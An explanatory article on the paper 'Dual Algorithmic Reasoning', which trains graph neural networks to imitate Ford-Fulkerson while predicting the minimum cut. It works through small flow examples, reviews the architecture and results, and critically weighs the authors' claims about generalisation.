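# "Dual Algorithmic Reasoning" by Numeroso, Bacciu and Veličković: learning maximum flow and minimum cut together

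## Maximum flow, minimum cut and networks that imitate algorithms

*Dual Algorithmic Reasoning* is a 2023 paper by Danilo Numeroso and Davide Bacciu of the University of Pisa and Petar Veličković of DeepMind. They trained a neural network to imitate the Ford-Fulkerson algorithm, a textbook method for finding how much of something, such as water or data, can pass through a system of links with limited capacity. They also trained it to predict the minimum cut, the solution to a closely related problem, which marks the system's bottleneck. They claim that this extra task makes the imitation more accurate, including on graphs that are larger than those in training or of a different type. They also claim that the trained network helps distinguish arteries, veins and capillaries when reused on maps of blood vessels in mouse brains, and that learning flow and cut together is critical to that result.

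### A flow through five edges

A flow network is a set of nodes joined by one-way edges, with a source s, a sink t, and a capacity on every edge. The example used below has four nodes, s, a, b and t, and five edges: s→a with capacity 4, s→b with 3, a→t with 2, a→b with 1, and b→t with 5.

A flow puts an amount on each edge. No edge can carry more than its capacity (the capacity constraint), and whatever enters a node other than s or t must also leave it (the conservation constraint). If 3 units reach a, for example, 2 might go on to t and 1 to b. The value of a flow is the amount leaving s, which is also the amount arriving at t, and the maximum flow is the flow with the largest value. Numeroso and colleagues store a flow as a signed matrix, in which 3 units from s to a also appear as −3 from a to s. Conservation then means that each row adds up to zero, except the rows for s and t. In the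 example above, the row for a adds up to −3 + 2 + 1 = 0.

Ford and Fulkerson published their algorithm in 1956. It starts with no flow on any edge. In each round, it finds a route from s to t that can still carry more flow (an augmenting path) and sends as much along it as the edge with the least spare capacity allows. It stops when no such route remains. On the small network, it needs three rounds.

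| Edge | Capacity | Flow after s-a-t | Flow after s-b-t | Flow after s-a-b-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s→a | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| s→b | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| a→t | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a→b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b→t | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Total reaching t | | 2 | 5 | 6 |

An edge's residual capacity is the amount of flow it can still take. After two rounds, a→t and s→b have none left, so the only remaining path is s-a-b-t, and a→b limits it to 1 unit. The next search finds no path. One more unit could go from s to a, but s→b and both edges out of a are full. The edge b→t has spare capacity, but no more flow can reach b. Only s and a are still reachable from s, and the total flow is 6.

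In Stanford CS/MS&E 331's lecture slides *Dual Algorithmic Reasoning*, every edge with flow on it also gets a backward edge, whose residual capacity is the amount already sent. Sending flow along a backward edge takes back flow sent earlier, so the algorithm can undo a poor early choice. This example happens not to need backward edges, but suppose s→a had capacity 2 and b→t had capacity 3, and the algorithm began with 1 unit along s-a-b-t, then sent 1 along s-a-t and 2 along s-b-t. Using only forward edges, it would stop at 4. However, s→b has 1 unit free, the unit on a→b can be withdrawn, and a→t has room for it. The route s-b-a-t, which runs backwards along a→b, brings the total to 5, the maximum.

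### The cut as the dual problem

We can confirm that 6 is the maximum flow by looking at cuts. A cut splits the nodes into a source side, containing s, and a sink side, containing t. Its capacity is the sum of the capacities of the edges that cross from the source side to the sink side. Edges going the other way are not counted. The small network has only four cuts. With s alone on the source side, the capacity is 4 + 3 = 7. With s and a it is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, with s and b it is 4 + 5 = 9, and with s, a and b it is 2 + 5 = 7. The minimum cut therefore has {s, a} as its source side, which is the set of nodes still reachable when Ford-Fulkerson stopped.

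Everything that travels from s to t has to cross every cut, so no flow can exceed the capacity of any cut. This is weak duality, and it bounds the answer even before the algorithm finishes. The flow of 5 after two rounds and the cut of 7 around s place the answer between 5 and 7. Strong duality, which for flows is the max-flow min-cut theorem, means that the largest flow equals the smallest cut. This follows from how the algorithm ends. The nodes still reachable from s form the source side of a cut. Each edge leaving that side must be full, or the node at its far end would be reachable too. Each edge coming back into it must be empty, or its backward edge would make another node reachable. The flow across this cut therefore equals the cut's capacity, so by weak duality no flow can be larger and no cut can be smaller.

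Numeroso (2024), in the dissertation *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks*, gives the general form of duality for linear programs. The primal problem is to maximise w·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, and the dual is to minimise b·y subject to Aᵀy ≥ w and y ≥ 0. Weak duality follows because w·x ≤ y·Ax ≤ b·y.

For the small network, let x hold the amounts sent along the three routes from s to t. The dual problem is to give each edge a nonnegative weight so that the weights along every route add up to at least 1 and the sum of capacity times weight over all edges is as small as possible. A weight of 1 on s→b, a→t and a→b, and 0 elsewhere, achieves this minimum. The sum is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and the edges with weight 1 form the minimum cut.

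Those edges are also the critical ones. Removing one unit of capacity from s→b lowers the maximum flow to 5, while removing one from s→a leaves it at 6. The capacities alone don't show which edges are critical. Numeroso and colleagues' main reason for including the minimum cut is that a neural network must identify the critical edges to solve max-flow, and the cut identifies them. They also had a practical reason. Earlier work had found that training on several similar algorithms at once helps because they share sub-routines, but similar algorithms are hard to find for one as complex as Ford-Fulkerson. The dual problem provides a related task to train on without requiring a second algorithm.

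The argument is plausible, but in a large graph the cut fixes only the flow on the edges that cross it, not how the flow divides on either side. Experiments are needed to tell whether the cut helps enough to matter.

### Learning the steps

Neural algorithmic reasoning is the attempt to train neural networks to carry out the steps of classical algorithms. Veličković and Blundell (2021), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, set out the programme that the 2023 paper follows. The usual tool is a graph neural network, which works by message passing. Every node i holds a vector of numbers, h_i. In each round a small learned function φ computes a message for every edge from the vectors at its two ends and the features of the edge, e_ij. Each node then pools the messages reaching it by taking their sum, mean or maximum (written ⊕), and another learned function, ψ, turns the result into the node's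 new vector:

h_i ← ψ( h_i , ⊕_j φ(h_i, h_j, e_ij) )

Compare this with the Bellman-Ford algorithm for shortest paths, which Ford-Fulkerson can use to find its augmenting paths. Bellman-Ford keeps one number per node, the shortest distance found so far from s. In each round a node v looks at every neighbour u, adds the length of the edge between them to u's distance, and keeps the smallest result:

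d_v ← min( d_v , min_u (d_u + w_uv) )

The two formulas have the same form. If every usable edge in the small network has length 1, the distance computation initially takes two rounds to reach t. Once a→t and s→b are full, it takes three rounds, along the path s-a-b-t.

This match is called algorithmic alignment. Under the formal definition, which Numeroso takes from a 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues, a neural network aligns with an algorithm if replacing each of its modules with the corresponding piece of the algorithm would reproduce the algorithm, and if each module can learn its piece from few examples. For Bellman-Ford, the message function φ only has to learn addition, provided the pooling is a maximum or minimum, which already selects the best neighbour. A plain feed-forward network would have to learn addition, what a neighbour is and how to compare neighbours, all from data. Functions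 built from ReLU units, the most common kind, also tend to continue in straight lines outside the range of their training data, which is usually a drawback but suits addition because addition is linear.

Alignment also determines the overall layout, called encode-process-decode. An encoder turns the inputs (capacities, the identity of s and t) into vectors, a processor (the graph neural network itself) updates them, and a decoder reads answers out of them. Researchers generally keep the encoder and decoder as simple as they can, often a single linear map each, so that whatever the model learns about the algorithm ends up in the processor. The processor uses the same weights at every step, so it can run for more steps on a bigger graph, whereas a fixed stack of k different layers can carry information at most k edges. Numeroso and colleagues use two processors, one to find paths and one to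 update the flow.

The model also learns from hints, which are intermediate states of the algorithm. The columns of the table above are hints, each showing the flow after a round and the path that led to it. Training penalizes errors in every intermediate flow as well as the final one. The model's output at each step becomes part of its input at the next. Without hints, little would tie the model to Ford-Fulkerson in particular. Numeroso gives the example of sorting, where all correct algorithms produce the same output from the same list and differ only in their intermediate steps. However, errors can build up when outputs are fed back in, since a wrong path in round one spoils the flow in round two.

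These choices seem to help models handle larger inputs. In a 2023 essay for The Gradient, also titled *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Veličković reports that a shared processor, maximum pooling and step-by-step supervision let earlier models do path-finding on inputs five times larger than those in training. This still falls far short of an algorithm's guarantee for every valid input.

### Why not just run the algorithm?

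Ford-Fulkerson already computes the maximum flow, so a network that imitates it can at best match its result, and usually will not. Veličković concedes this in his essay in The Gradient and quotes a reviewer of an earlier paper, who wrote, "I am just not sure that this research should even exist."

One of his replies is that learned networks can be faster. For a hard problem in configuring computer networks, he and his collaborators built a learned approximation that ran more than 490 times faster than the previous best method on certain configurations, while satisfying over 90% of the constraints on average. This argument has little force for maximum flow, which ordinary algorithms solve in reasonable time. The reply that applies to flow is that an algorithm's answer is guaranteed only for the numbers it is given, and real data seldom arrive as one clean number per edge.

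His main example is the origin of the maximum flow problem. Harris and Ross (1955), in *Fundamentals of a Method for Evaluating Rail Net Capacities*, studied the railways of the western Soviet Union and its satellites for the US Air Force, which wanted to know where bombing would do most to stop traffic. They found that the network could carry at most 163,000 tons a day from east to west, and they drew the bottleneck on the map. They tested whether a flow was maximal in the way described above, by looking for a set of full links whose removal separates the origins from the destinations. But they wrote that evaluating the capacities "is, to a considerable extent, an art". A line's capacity depended on gradients and curves, locomotives and their condition, passing tracks, repair shops, the skill of the crews, and the weather.

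A more awkward difficulty is that an edge's capacity may depend on what happens to other edges. Harris and Ross imagine two towns joined by a direct line and a roundabout one, which together pass 40 trains a day. If bombers cut the direct line, the roundabout line can on paper pass 10 trains a day. But the terminals at both ends were built to handle 40, so it might now manage 15 to 18. Harris and Ross conclude that the concept of capacity is vague for a single piece of track.

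Even an accurate average capacity can give the wrong maximum flow. Suppose that in the small network a→b can carry 1 unit on bad days and 3 on good ones, equally often. Its average capacity is 2, and with that value Ford-Fulkerson returns a maximum flow of 7. The true maximum is 6 on bad days and 7 on good ones, or 6.5 on average. The bottleneck also changes, since {s, a} is no longer a minimum cut on good days. Ford-Fulkerson runs correctly, but replacing the varying capacity with a single number discards information that the answer depends on.

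Veličković takes the railway study as showing that people cannot hope, in general, to make this translation by hand, which is a stronger claim than Harris and Ross made. They thought that quite a few specialists, given reliable data, could estimate with considerable accuracy how many trains a system would carry in normal conditions. Wartime estimates were harder, and time was short. They proposed that the specialist judge capacities between whole operating divisions of the railway and leave the arithmetic to assistants. The study is therefore good evidence that the numbers depend on judgement, but it gives less support to the claim that this judgement must fail.

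One could have a neural network estimate the capacities and then run the real algorithm on them. This creates what Veličković and Blundell call the algorithmic bottleneck, because the raw data, however rich, must be reduced to one number per edge, which the algorithm then treats as exact. With little training data the estimates will be poor, and no later step can correct them. The algorithm also works in discrete steps, so it gives no useful gradient for training the estimator, although researchers have found ways around that.

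They propose replacing the algorithm too. Their method first trains an encoder, processor and decoder on synthetic graphs, where the right answers are easy to generate. It then discards the encoder and decoder, freezes the processor, and trains a new encoder and decoder on the real data. Each edge can now supply a whole vector to the computation. As support, they cite a reinforcement-learning system whose processor was trained this way to imitate value iteration, a standard planning algorithm. It compared favourably with a system that applied value iteration directly to estimated quantities, which ran into the bottleneck when data were scarce.

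A frozen processor only approximates the algorithm, so it lacks the algorithm's guarantee. Nobody can prove that it still behaves like the algorithm when a new encoder feeds it vectors unlike those it was trained on. On a graph with trustworthy capacities, Ford-Fulkerson itself would be the better choice, but it can't be run on the mouse-brain data because they give no capacities for the vessels.

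## How the network learns the flow and the cut together

### A companion task for Ford-Fulkerson

Training one network on several algorithms works best when the algorithms share steps. For example, Prim's algorithm finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes of a graph, and Dijkstra's algorithm finds shortest paths, but both keep the unvisited nodes in a queue, take out the node with the smallest key and update its neighbours' keys. The key in Prim's algorithm is the weight of the connecting edge, and Dijkstra's algorithm adds the distance already travelled to that weight.

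In *How to transfer algorithmic reasoning knowledge to learn new algorithms?*, Xhonneux, Deac and colleagues (2021) studied transfer between related algorithms like these. They gave a network every intermediate step of one algorithm but only the inputs and final outputs of another. Reusing a processor trained on the first algorithm did little for the second, whether they froze it, kept training it or ran it beside a new one, but training a shared processor on both algorithms at once helped.

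Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, then trained a single processor on a much more varied set of algorithms, including sorting, searching, path-finding and geometry. They found that this works as long as the network can learn each algorithm well by itself. This condition is hard to meet for Ford-Fulkerson, which is difficult to learn. Bellman-Ford also finds paths, but Numeroso writes that it is unclear which other algorithms have to find bottleneck edges.

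Numeroso and colleagues therefore chose the minimum cut, which identifies the critical edges without requiring the network to imitate a second algorithm. This also saves computation if Ford-Fulkerson is the only algorithm of interest.

They also expect fewer errors to carry over from one step to the next. Numeroso's example is a flow update that uses an edge outside the minimum cut, which can spoil later rounds. This fits the earlier example where the algorithm had to take back a unit from a→b, an edge in none of that network's minimum cuts. Avoiding every edge outside the cut wouldn't work, though, because s→a in the original network is outside the minimum cut and still has to carry 3 units.

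All this assumes that the network can learn the cut. Numeroso and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Fereydounian and colleagues that graph neural networks can compute minimum cuts. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights, so the accuracy of the predicted cuts still needs testing.

### One step of the model

Ford-Fulkerson is hard to imitate because it does not specify which augmenting path to take. Georgiev and Liò (2020), in *Neural Bipartite Matching*, were the first to train a graph neural network on the algorithm. They initially used paths from standard search methods as targets, but this penalized the network for choosing a different, equally valid path. They then gave every edge an extra weight, separate from its capacity, and made the path with the smallest total weight the target. Ties were rare, so there was nearly always one correct path, which Bellman-Ford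 could find.

Their task was to pair up nodes from two groups, which is a maximum flow problem in which every capacity is 1. With up to five attempts to find a path, the network reached the maximum in at least 99.8% of cases, even on graphs eight times larger than those in training. In that version the network only found the paths and ordinary code did the rest, so a bad path could make the flow too small but not invalid.

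Numeroso and colleagues kept the extra weights but set a harder task, with general graphs, varying capacities and a network that outputs the flow itself. Each step begins with two linear encoders, one for the nodes (which one is s and which is t) and one for the edges (capacity, extra weight and current flow). Residual capacity is capacity minus flow, so a linear encoder can compute it.

The first processor, P_BF, imitates Bellman-Ford. It combines the encoded nodes Z_V and edges Z_E with its own node vectors from the previous step, which start at zero:

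H⁽ᵗ⁾ = P_BF( Z_V , Z_E , H⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ )

A decoder then turns these vectors into a path, p⁽ᵗ⁾, in which every node points to the node before it. In the third round on the small network, t should point to b, b to a, and a to s, which gives the path s-a-b-t.

The second processor, P_F, receives this path along with everything else, and a decoder g_F reads two answers out of it:

{ F⁽ᵗ⁾ , c } = g_F( P_F( Z_V ∪ {p⁽ᵗ⁾} , Z_E , H⁽ᵗ⁾ ) )

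F is the flow matrix. The cut c has one label per node, 0 for the source side and 1 for the sink side, so the correct labels for s, a, b and t are 0, 0, 1 and 1. An edge belongs to the cut if it runs from a node labelled 0 to a node labelled 1. F and c then become inputs to the next step.

For the flow, P_F has to learn the following update, where Δ is the smallest residual capacity on the path:

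Δ = min ( c_uv − f_uv ) over the edges u→v of the path

f_uv ← f_uv + Δ and f_vu ← f_vu − Δ

In the third round, the residual capacities along s-a-b-t are 2, 1 and 2, so Δ is 1. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix swaps the two signs and takes the minimum over full capacities instead of residual ones. The dissertation corrects the signs but not the minimum. Georgiev and Liò's network has separate outputs for the bottleneck and the new capacities, whereas P_F covers both with a single prediction of F.

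The hints give the network paths and intermediate flows to copy, but the only target for the cut is the final one. Ford-Fulkerson finds the cut only when it stops, so this part of the training is not really imitation. The network has to learn its own way of getting from the capacities to the cut.

Early in training, Numeroso and colleagues used teacher forcing, feeding the network the true paths and flows instead of its own predictions. They phased this out gradually, and for most of the training the network worked from its own outputs, including its mistakes.

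Both P_BF and P_F work by message passing, and the team tried two types of processor for them. In their message-passing neural network (MPNN), every node receives messages from every other node, whether or not an edge connects them. In a Pointer Graph Network (PGN), a node receives messages only from its neighbours, which are defined by the graph and by hints such as the current augmenting path. In the small network, an MPNN can pass a message from s to t in one round, while a PGN needs at least two because no edge joins s and t.

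They also tried maximum, mean and sum as the pooling operation. Maximum pooling suits Bellman-Ford, which is a dynamic programming algorithm, but Numeroso notes that maximum flow is difficult to express as dynamic programming. There was therefore no clear reason to prefer maximum pooling for the whole task.

### Three versions of the model

To find out whether the cut helps, Numeroso and colleagues built three versions of the model. The dual version is the one just described. The primal version is the same but without the cut output, so it learns only paths and flows. The pipeline version has a third processor, trained only to predict the minimum cut, and passes that prediction to the rest of the model as an extra input. It tests whether the network needs to learn both problems jointly or only needs to be given the cut.

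The primal version neither predicts the cut nor receives a predicted cut as input. If the dual version does better, we can't tell from that comparison alone which difference is responsible. The pipeline version helps separate the two because it supplies the cut as an input without joint training. The test is still imperfect because the pipeline has the additional weights of a second processor, and if that processor gets the cut wrong, the flow prediction is based on incorrect information.

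### Making the output a valid flow

A raw prediction of F is just a table of numbers. Nothing gives it the matching signs of a flow matrix or makes it obey the capacity and conservation constraints. (For conservation, the paper prints a sum of F_ij and F_ji terms instead of the row sum Σ_j F_ij = 0. If edges run both ways, these terms cancel in any signed matrix, so the printed equation would rule nothing out.)

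The model fixes the signs simply by replacing F with F − Fᵀ, which subtracts from each entry the entry for the opposite direction. If the raw values for an edge are 0.9 in one direction and −0.3 in the other, the new values are 0.9 − (−0.3) = 1.2 and −0.3 − 0.9 = −1.2, which are equal and opposite, as required.

Next, the model applies the hyperbolic tangent, a function that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1, and multiplies each entry by the edge's capacity:

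F = tanh( F − Fᵀ ) ⊙ C

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If the edge in the example has capacity 2, its flow becomes tanh(1.2) × 2 ≈ 1.67. The network in effect predicts what fraction of each capacity to use, so no edge can exceed its limit. The formula fits edges that have the same capacity in both directions. On a one-way edge, a negative result would mean flow in the forbidden direction.

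A maximum flow fills every edge of the minimum cut, but the network can't completely fill an edge because tanh approaches 1 without reaching it. To use 99% of a capacity, the difference F − Fᵀ must be about 2.65, and for 99.9% it must be about 3.8. The slope of tanh is also nearly flat by then (about 0.02 at the 99% mark), so training does little to close the remaining gap. The lost flow may be tiny, but it is lost on the minimum-cut edges, whose capacities determine the value of the maximum flow.

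Conservation is harder. Numeroso saw no clear way to enforce it inside the network while keeping the whole model trainable by gradient descent. Instead, a hand-written procedure repairs the flow after the network has finished. It has two stages:

1. Each node that receives more than it sends returns the surplus to s. Each node that sends more than it receives reduces what it sends towards t. This stage ignores capacities, so rerouted flow may overload an edge.
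2. Starting from s, the procedure looks for paths with overloaded edges, cuts the flow on those edges down to capacity, and reduces what s sends to match. It repeats this until no violations remain.

(The second stage also has a slip in the pseudocode, where the loop runs until the flow leaving s equals the total capacity leaving s. On the small network it would never stop, because that capacity is 7 and the maximum flow is 6.)

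Suppose the network produced the following flow on the small network.

| Edge | Capacity | Network's output | After repair | Maximum flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s→a | 4 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3 |
| s→b | 3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3 |
| a→t | 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2 |
| a→b | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| b→t | 5 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Total reaching t | | 5.9 | 5.5 | 6 |

Node a receives 3.0 and sends 2.7, so it returns 0.3 to s. Node b receives 3.6 and sends 4.0, so it reduces the flow on b→t by 0.4. No edge is over capacity afterwards, so the second stage changes nothing. Numeroso and colleagues plotted the conservation error at every node of their test graphs. After the repair, it had disappeared everywhere except at s and t, which are supposed to send and receive flow.

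### A valid flow can still be too small

Numeroso, Bacciu and Veličković take this to show that one can extract a correct solution from the network's output. The solution is correct in that it obeys the constraints, but the procedure doesn't ensure that it is a maximum flow. In the example, the repair moves the total further from 6 because it settles each imbalance by removing flow. Node a had excess flow, b had too little, and a→b had room for another 0.2, but the procedure doesn't check for such matches.

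Wiesler and Baxley (2026), in *Graph Neural Network-Informed Predictive Flows for Faster Ford-Fulkerson and PAC-Learnability*, avoid this problem by keeping the real algorithm. Their network runs once, at the start, and gives every edge a score for how useful it is likely to be. Ford-Fulkerson then takes the edge with the highest score, searches for a path from s to t through it, and sends as much flow as the path allows. It continues until no augmenting path is left, so the final flow is a maximum however bad the scores are. Bad scores only cost time. (The printed pseudocode needs a small fix, because if the top-scoring edge leads to a dead end, the loop will keep choosing it.)

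They describe a second method, which builds on 2023 work by Davies and colleagues and would apply directly to a network like the dual model. A network predicts the whole flow, a repair step makes it valid, and Ford-Fulkerson continues from there. Starting from the repaired flow in the table, Ford-Fulkerson would add 0.1 along s-a-t, 0.2 along s-b-t and 0.2 along s-a-b-t, reaching the exact maximum of 6. Although the repaired flow is already close to the maximum, this takes three rounds, the same number as starting from zero.

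It is unknown whether either method saves time in practice. Wiesler and Baxley claim significantly fewer rounds in their abstract, but they report no experiments and list them as future work.

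## Does learning the cut improve generalisation?

Numeroso and colleagues tested the three versions of the model on random graphs. They trained them on 1,000 graphs of 16 nodes, each made of two communities. An edge joins two nodes with 75% probability if they are in the same community and 5% if they are in different ones. Each of the two tests used 128 graphs of 64 nodes. The out-of-distribution test used two-community graphs, and the out-of-family test used bipartite graphs, whose nodes form two groups with edges only between the groups. Capacities in the two-community graphs are whole numbers from 0 to 10, rescaled before use, while those in the bipartite graphs are either 0 or 1. The out-of-family test therefore differs from training in graph size, structure and capacities.

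The main measure is the mean absolute error (MAE) of the final flow, the average gap between predicted and true values. The table gives it for PGN-max, the Pointer Graph Network with maximum pooling, which did best on the larger two-community graphs. The first column comes from 128 validation graphs of the same size and type as the training graphs. Results are averages over five runs, with the spread shown after ±.

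| Version | Two-community, 16 nodes | Two-community, 64 nodes | Bipartite, 64 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primal | 0.218 | 0.266 | 0.56 ± 0.23 |
| Dual | 0.183 | 0.234 | 0.49 ± 0.22 |
| Pipeline | 0.189 | 0.256 | 0.45 ± 0.18 |
| No algorithm | 0.256 | 0.314 | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| Random guessing | 0.553 | 0.740 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

On the larger two-community graphs, the dual version's error is 12% lower than the primal version's, and the variation between runs is far too small to explain the gap. Adding the cut also lowers the error for the other three combinations of processor and pooling, by 7% to 12%. Learning the steps of Ford-Fulkerson helps slightly more than adding the cut. The primal version, which learns those steps, has an error 15% lower than the 0.314 of a network trained to output the flow directly.

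However, the dual version is already 16% better than the primal version on 16-node graphs. Its advantage doesn't grow on larger graphs, and the same is true of both fully connected networks (MPNNs). Only PGN-mean gains more from the cut at 64 nodes than at 16. Learning the cut makes the network more accurate on two-community graphs of both sizes, but it doesn't clearly help the network generalise to larger graphs.

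### Edge error and total flow

The dual version's advantage is much larger on a second measure, the gap between the predicted and true maximum flow. Numeroso and colleagues took the predicted maximum flow to be the larger of two totals, the predicted flow leaving s and the predicted flow arriving at t. For PGN-max on the larger two-community graphs, the average gap was 7.86 for the primal version and 0.34 for the dual version, a 96% reduction.

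Both results can be true because the total flow depends only on the few edges at s. Given the edge probabilities, a 64-node graph has about 795 edges, and only about 25 of them touch s. A large improvement on those 25 barely changes an average over all 795. Errors on those edges can also cancel in the total. If s sends 4 and 2 units along two edges that should carry 3 each, both edges are wrong by 1 but the total is exact.

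A graph may also have many maximum flows, because flow can often take different routes through the middle and still reach the same total. The edge error measures the difference from the one that Ford-Fulkerson found, so a model can predict the total accurately but the route poorly. One would expect this if the cut is what helps, because the cut determines the total but not the route.

The total is not the value of a valid flow, though, because it doesn't account for flow that appears or disappears at nodes between s and t. The repair procedure might lower the total, and the team reports no totals after repair.

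Numeroso takes the fall to 0.34 as a sign that the dual models use strong duality, the fact that the maximum flow and the minimum cut have the same value. To support this, he ran each network, combined its node vectors into one vector per graph by taking the largest value of each component, and fitted a linear model to predict the maximum flow from that vector. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the model does no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means it does worse. On two-community graphs, the dual version of PGN-max scored 1.00 and the primal version 0.69. On bipartite graphs, they scored 0.98 and −0.79.

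With mean pooling the results are much less consistent. The dual version of PGN-mean scored 0.93 on two-community graphs but −115 on bipartite ones. The pipeline version scored −0.13 on two-community graphs, even though its total flow was off by only 0.38. A low R² therefore doesn't mean that a network predicted the total flow badly, and the test is weaker evidence than the PGN-max scores alone suggest.

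### Learning the cut jointly or just having it

The pipeline version, which learns the cut first and passes it on as an input, helps show why the dual version does better. With PGN-max, it labels 98% of nodes correctly on 16-node graphs and gets most of the dual version's improvement. On 64-node graphs it labels only 61% correctly, where random guessing would get 50%. There it gets less than a third of the dual version's improvement in edge error, and its total flow is off by 7.58, almost as much as the primal version's.

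With mean pooling, the pipeline version gets every label right on the larger two-community graphs, and its flow error is almost the same as the dual version's:

| Processor | Primal | Dual | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGN-mean | 0.274 | 0.240 | 0.244 |
| MPNN-mean | 0.278 | 0.258 | 0.255 |

When both versions have the right cut, learning it jointly makes almost no difference, so the benefit seems to come from having the cut. Joint training does help the model find the right cut, since the dual version succeeds with either kind of pooling and the pipeline version with only one. The comparison slightly favours the dual version, though, because the pipeline used settings, such as the learning rate, that the team had tuned for the dual version.

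### Bipartite graphs

Numeroso and colleagues write that models that also learn the dual "consistently outperform" primal-only models on both kinds of graph. That holds for two-community graphs, but the flow errors on bipartite graphs don't support it.

| Processor | Primal | Dual | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGN-max | 0.56 ± 0.23 | 0.49 ± 0.22 | 0.45 ± 0.18 |
| PGN-mean | 1.09 ± 0.47 | 1.10 ± 0.30 | 0.98 ± 0.44 |
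| MPNN-max | 0.75 ± 0.47 | 0.71 ± 0.32 | 0.47 ± 0.23 |
| MPNN-mean | 0.75 ± 0.47 | 0.81 ± 0.09 | 0.64 ± 0.35 |

Two of the four dual models have a higher average error than their primal versions. The other two have a lower one, but the differences are much smaller than the spread between runs. Both the primal and dual versions of PGN-mean do worse than random guessing. (The two primal MPNN entries are identical down to the spread, which may be a copying error. If so, at least one of those comparisons is unreliable.)

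The team also reports that the dual models follow the algorithm's intermediate steps more closely. This again holds on two-community graphs, but on bipartite graphs both dual MPNNs have higher average errors on the intermediate flows than their primal versions.

The pipeline version has the lowest average flow error in every row, although with max pooling it gets only 90% to 95% of cut labels right and the dual version gets all of them. In these results, a more accurate cut does not come with a more accurate flow. The spreads are too wide to say confidently that either the pipeline or joint learning is better. Numeroso and colleagues partly blame the capacities of 0 or 1, which leave more room for error, and they accept that generalising to arbitrary types of graph is still difficult.

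### Why is the cut so easy to find?

All four dual models label every node correctly on the larger two-community graphs in every run, which is surprising because their flows are far from exact. Numeroso and colleagues describe the cut as easy to learn, but a rough count suggests it should be hard to carry over from small graphs to large ones.

Suppose s and t are in different communities. In a 16-node graph, each community has 8 nodes, so the expected number of edges joining the two communities is 8 × 8 × 0.05 ≈ 3. A single node has about 7 × 0.75 + 8 × 0.05 ≈ 6 edges. Capacities have the same average everywhere, so the cheapest way to separate s from t will usually be to cut between the communities. In a 64-node graph, about 32 × 32 × 0.05 ≈ 51 edges join the communities, but a single node has only about 31 × 0.75 + 32 × 0.05 ≈ 25. Now it is usually cheaper to isolate s or t. The typical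 minimum cut should therefore change between training and testing. (If s and t are in the same community, isolating one of them is likely to be cheapest at both sizes.)

A network that had only learned to label nodes by community would often be right on small graphs. On a large graph whose minimum cut isolates s, it would correctly label s and the 32 nodes of the other community, which is 33 nodes out of 64, or 52%. The PGN-max pipeline's fall from 98% to 61% looks like this kind of failure. To avoid it, a network would have to determine correctly, on all 128 graphs, whether the edges at s or the edges at t have less total capacity. Maximum pooling is poorly suited to this because it doesn't add capacities. The team tried sum pooling, which does add them, but didn't report the results.

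The dual models may get every label right because they read the cut from the last, failed search in their own run of the algorithm. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the pipeline versions with mean pooling also get every label right, and they predict the cut before predicting any flow.

Another possibility is that the placement of s and t makes the labels easy to predict. If the edges at s nearly always had less capacity than those at t, a fixed rule (label s as 0 and everything else as 1) would be almost perfect on large graphs without comparing anything. Neither the paper nor Numeroso's later account of the experiments specifies how s and t were placed, but counting the nodes on each side of the cut in the test graphs would largely settle the question.

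The total flow result is less impressive if the minimum cut usually isolates s or t, because the maximum flow then fills every edge at that node. A model that has learned the cut can get the total right by filling about 25 edges to capacity, without routing the flow well. If the rescaled capacities run from 0 to 1, those edges can carry about 12 units in total. The dual version's error of 0.34 is then about 3% of the total, and the primal version's error of 7.86 is well over half.

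### A general primal-dual network

In *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), He and Vitercik applied duality to a wider range of problems. They call the 2023 architecture "highly specialized" for Ford-Fulkerson, and note that maximum flow and minimum cut can both be solved efficiently and have the same optimal value. Their own network is mainly for NP-hard covering problems, which have no known efficient exact algorithm and whose optimal primal and dual values can differ.

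They write these problems as versions of minimum hitting set. The input is a list of weighted elements and a collection of sets of those elements, and the task is to find the selection with the smallest total weight that contains at least one element from every set. Minimum cut can also be written this way, with edges as the elements, capacities as the weights and the routes from s to t as the sets. In the small network used earlier, the routes are s-a-t, s-b-t and s-a-b-t. The selection with the smallest total capacity that contains an edge from each route is s→b, a→t and a→b, which is the minimum cut. Here the cut is the primal problem and the flow is the dual, the reverse of the 2023 setup.

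Their network imitates a known approximation algorithm. Each element e starts with a residual weight r_e equal to its full weight, and d_e is the number of sets containing e that the solution hasn't yet hit. In each round, the algorithm raises the dual value of every unhit set T by δ_T and then lowers the residual weights to match:

δ_T = min ( r_e / d_e ) over the elements e in T

r_e ← r_e − the sum of δ_T over the unhit sets containing e

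Any element whose residual weight reaches zero joins the solution. On the small network, the first round raises the dual values of the three routes to 2, 2.5 and 1, which uses up a→t and a→b. Only s-b-t still has no edge in the solution, so the second round adds 0.5 to its value, which uses up s→b. These three edges form the minimum cut, and the final dual values of 2, 3 and 1 are the amounts that the maximum flow sends along each route.

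The algorithm does not always find the best solution. In the vertex cover problem, the task is to find the set of nodes with the lowest total weight that touches every edge. On a triangle whose nodes each have weight 1, every edge gets 0.5 and the remaining weight of all three nodes reaches zero at the same time, so the algorithm chooses three nodes when two would be enough. It guarantees that the total weight is at most k times the lowest possible, where k is the size of the largest set (2 for vertex cover).

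The network is a bipartite graph, with primal variables on one side and dual variables on the other. It has one node for each element and one for each set, and an edge wherever a set contains an element. Each step sends messages from the elements to the sets with minimum pooling, then back with sum pooling, which matches the two formulas. Training supplies the correct δ_T at every step, whereas the 2023 model is given only the final cut. He and Vitercik prove that some choice of weights makes the network reproduce the algorithm exactly, although training may not find those weights. They also train on optimal solutions to small problems, which an exact solver can provide, so that the network can learn to find better solutions than the algorithm does.

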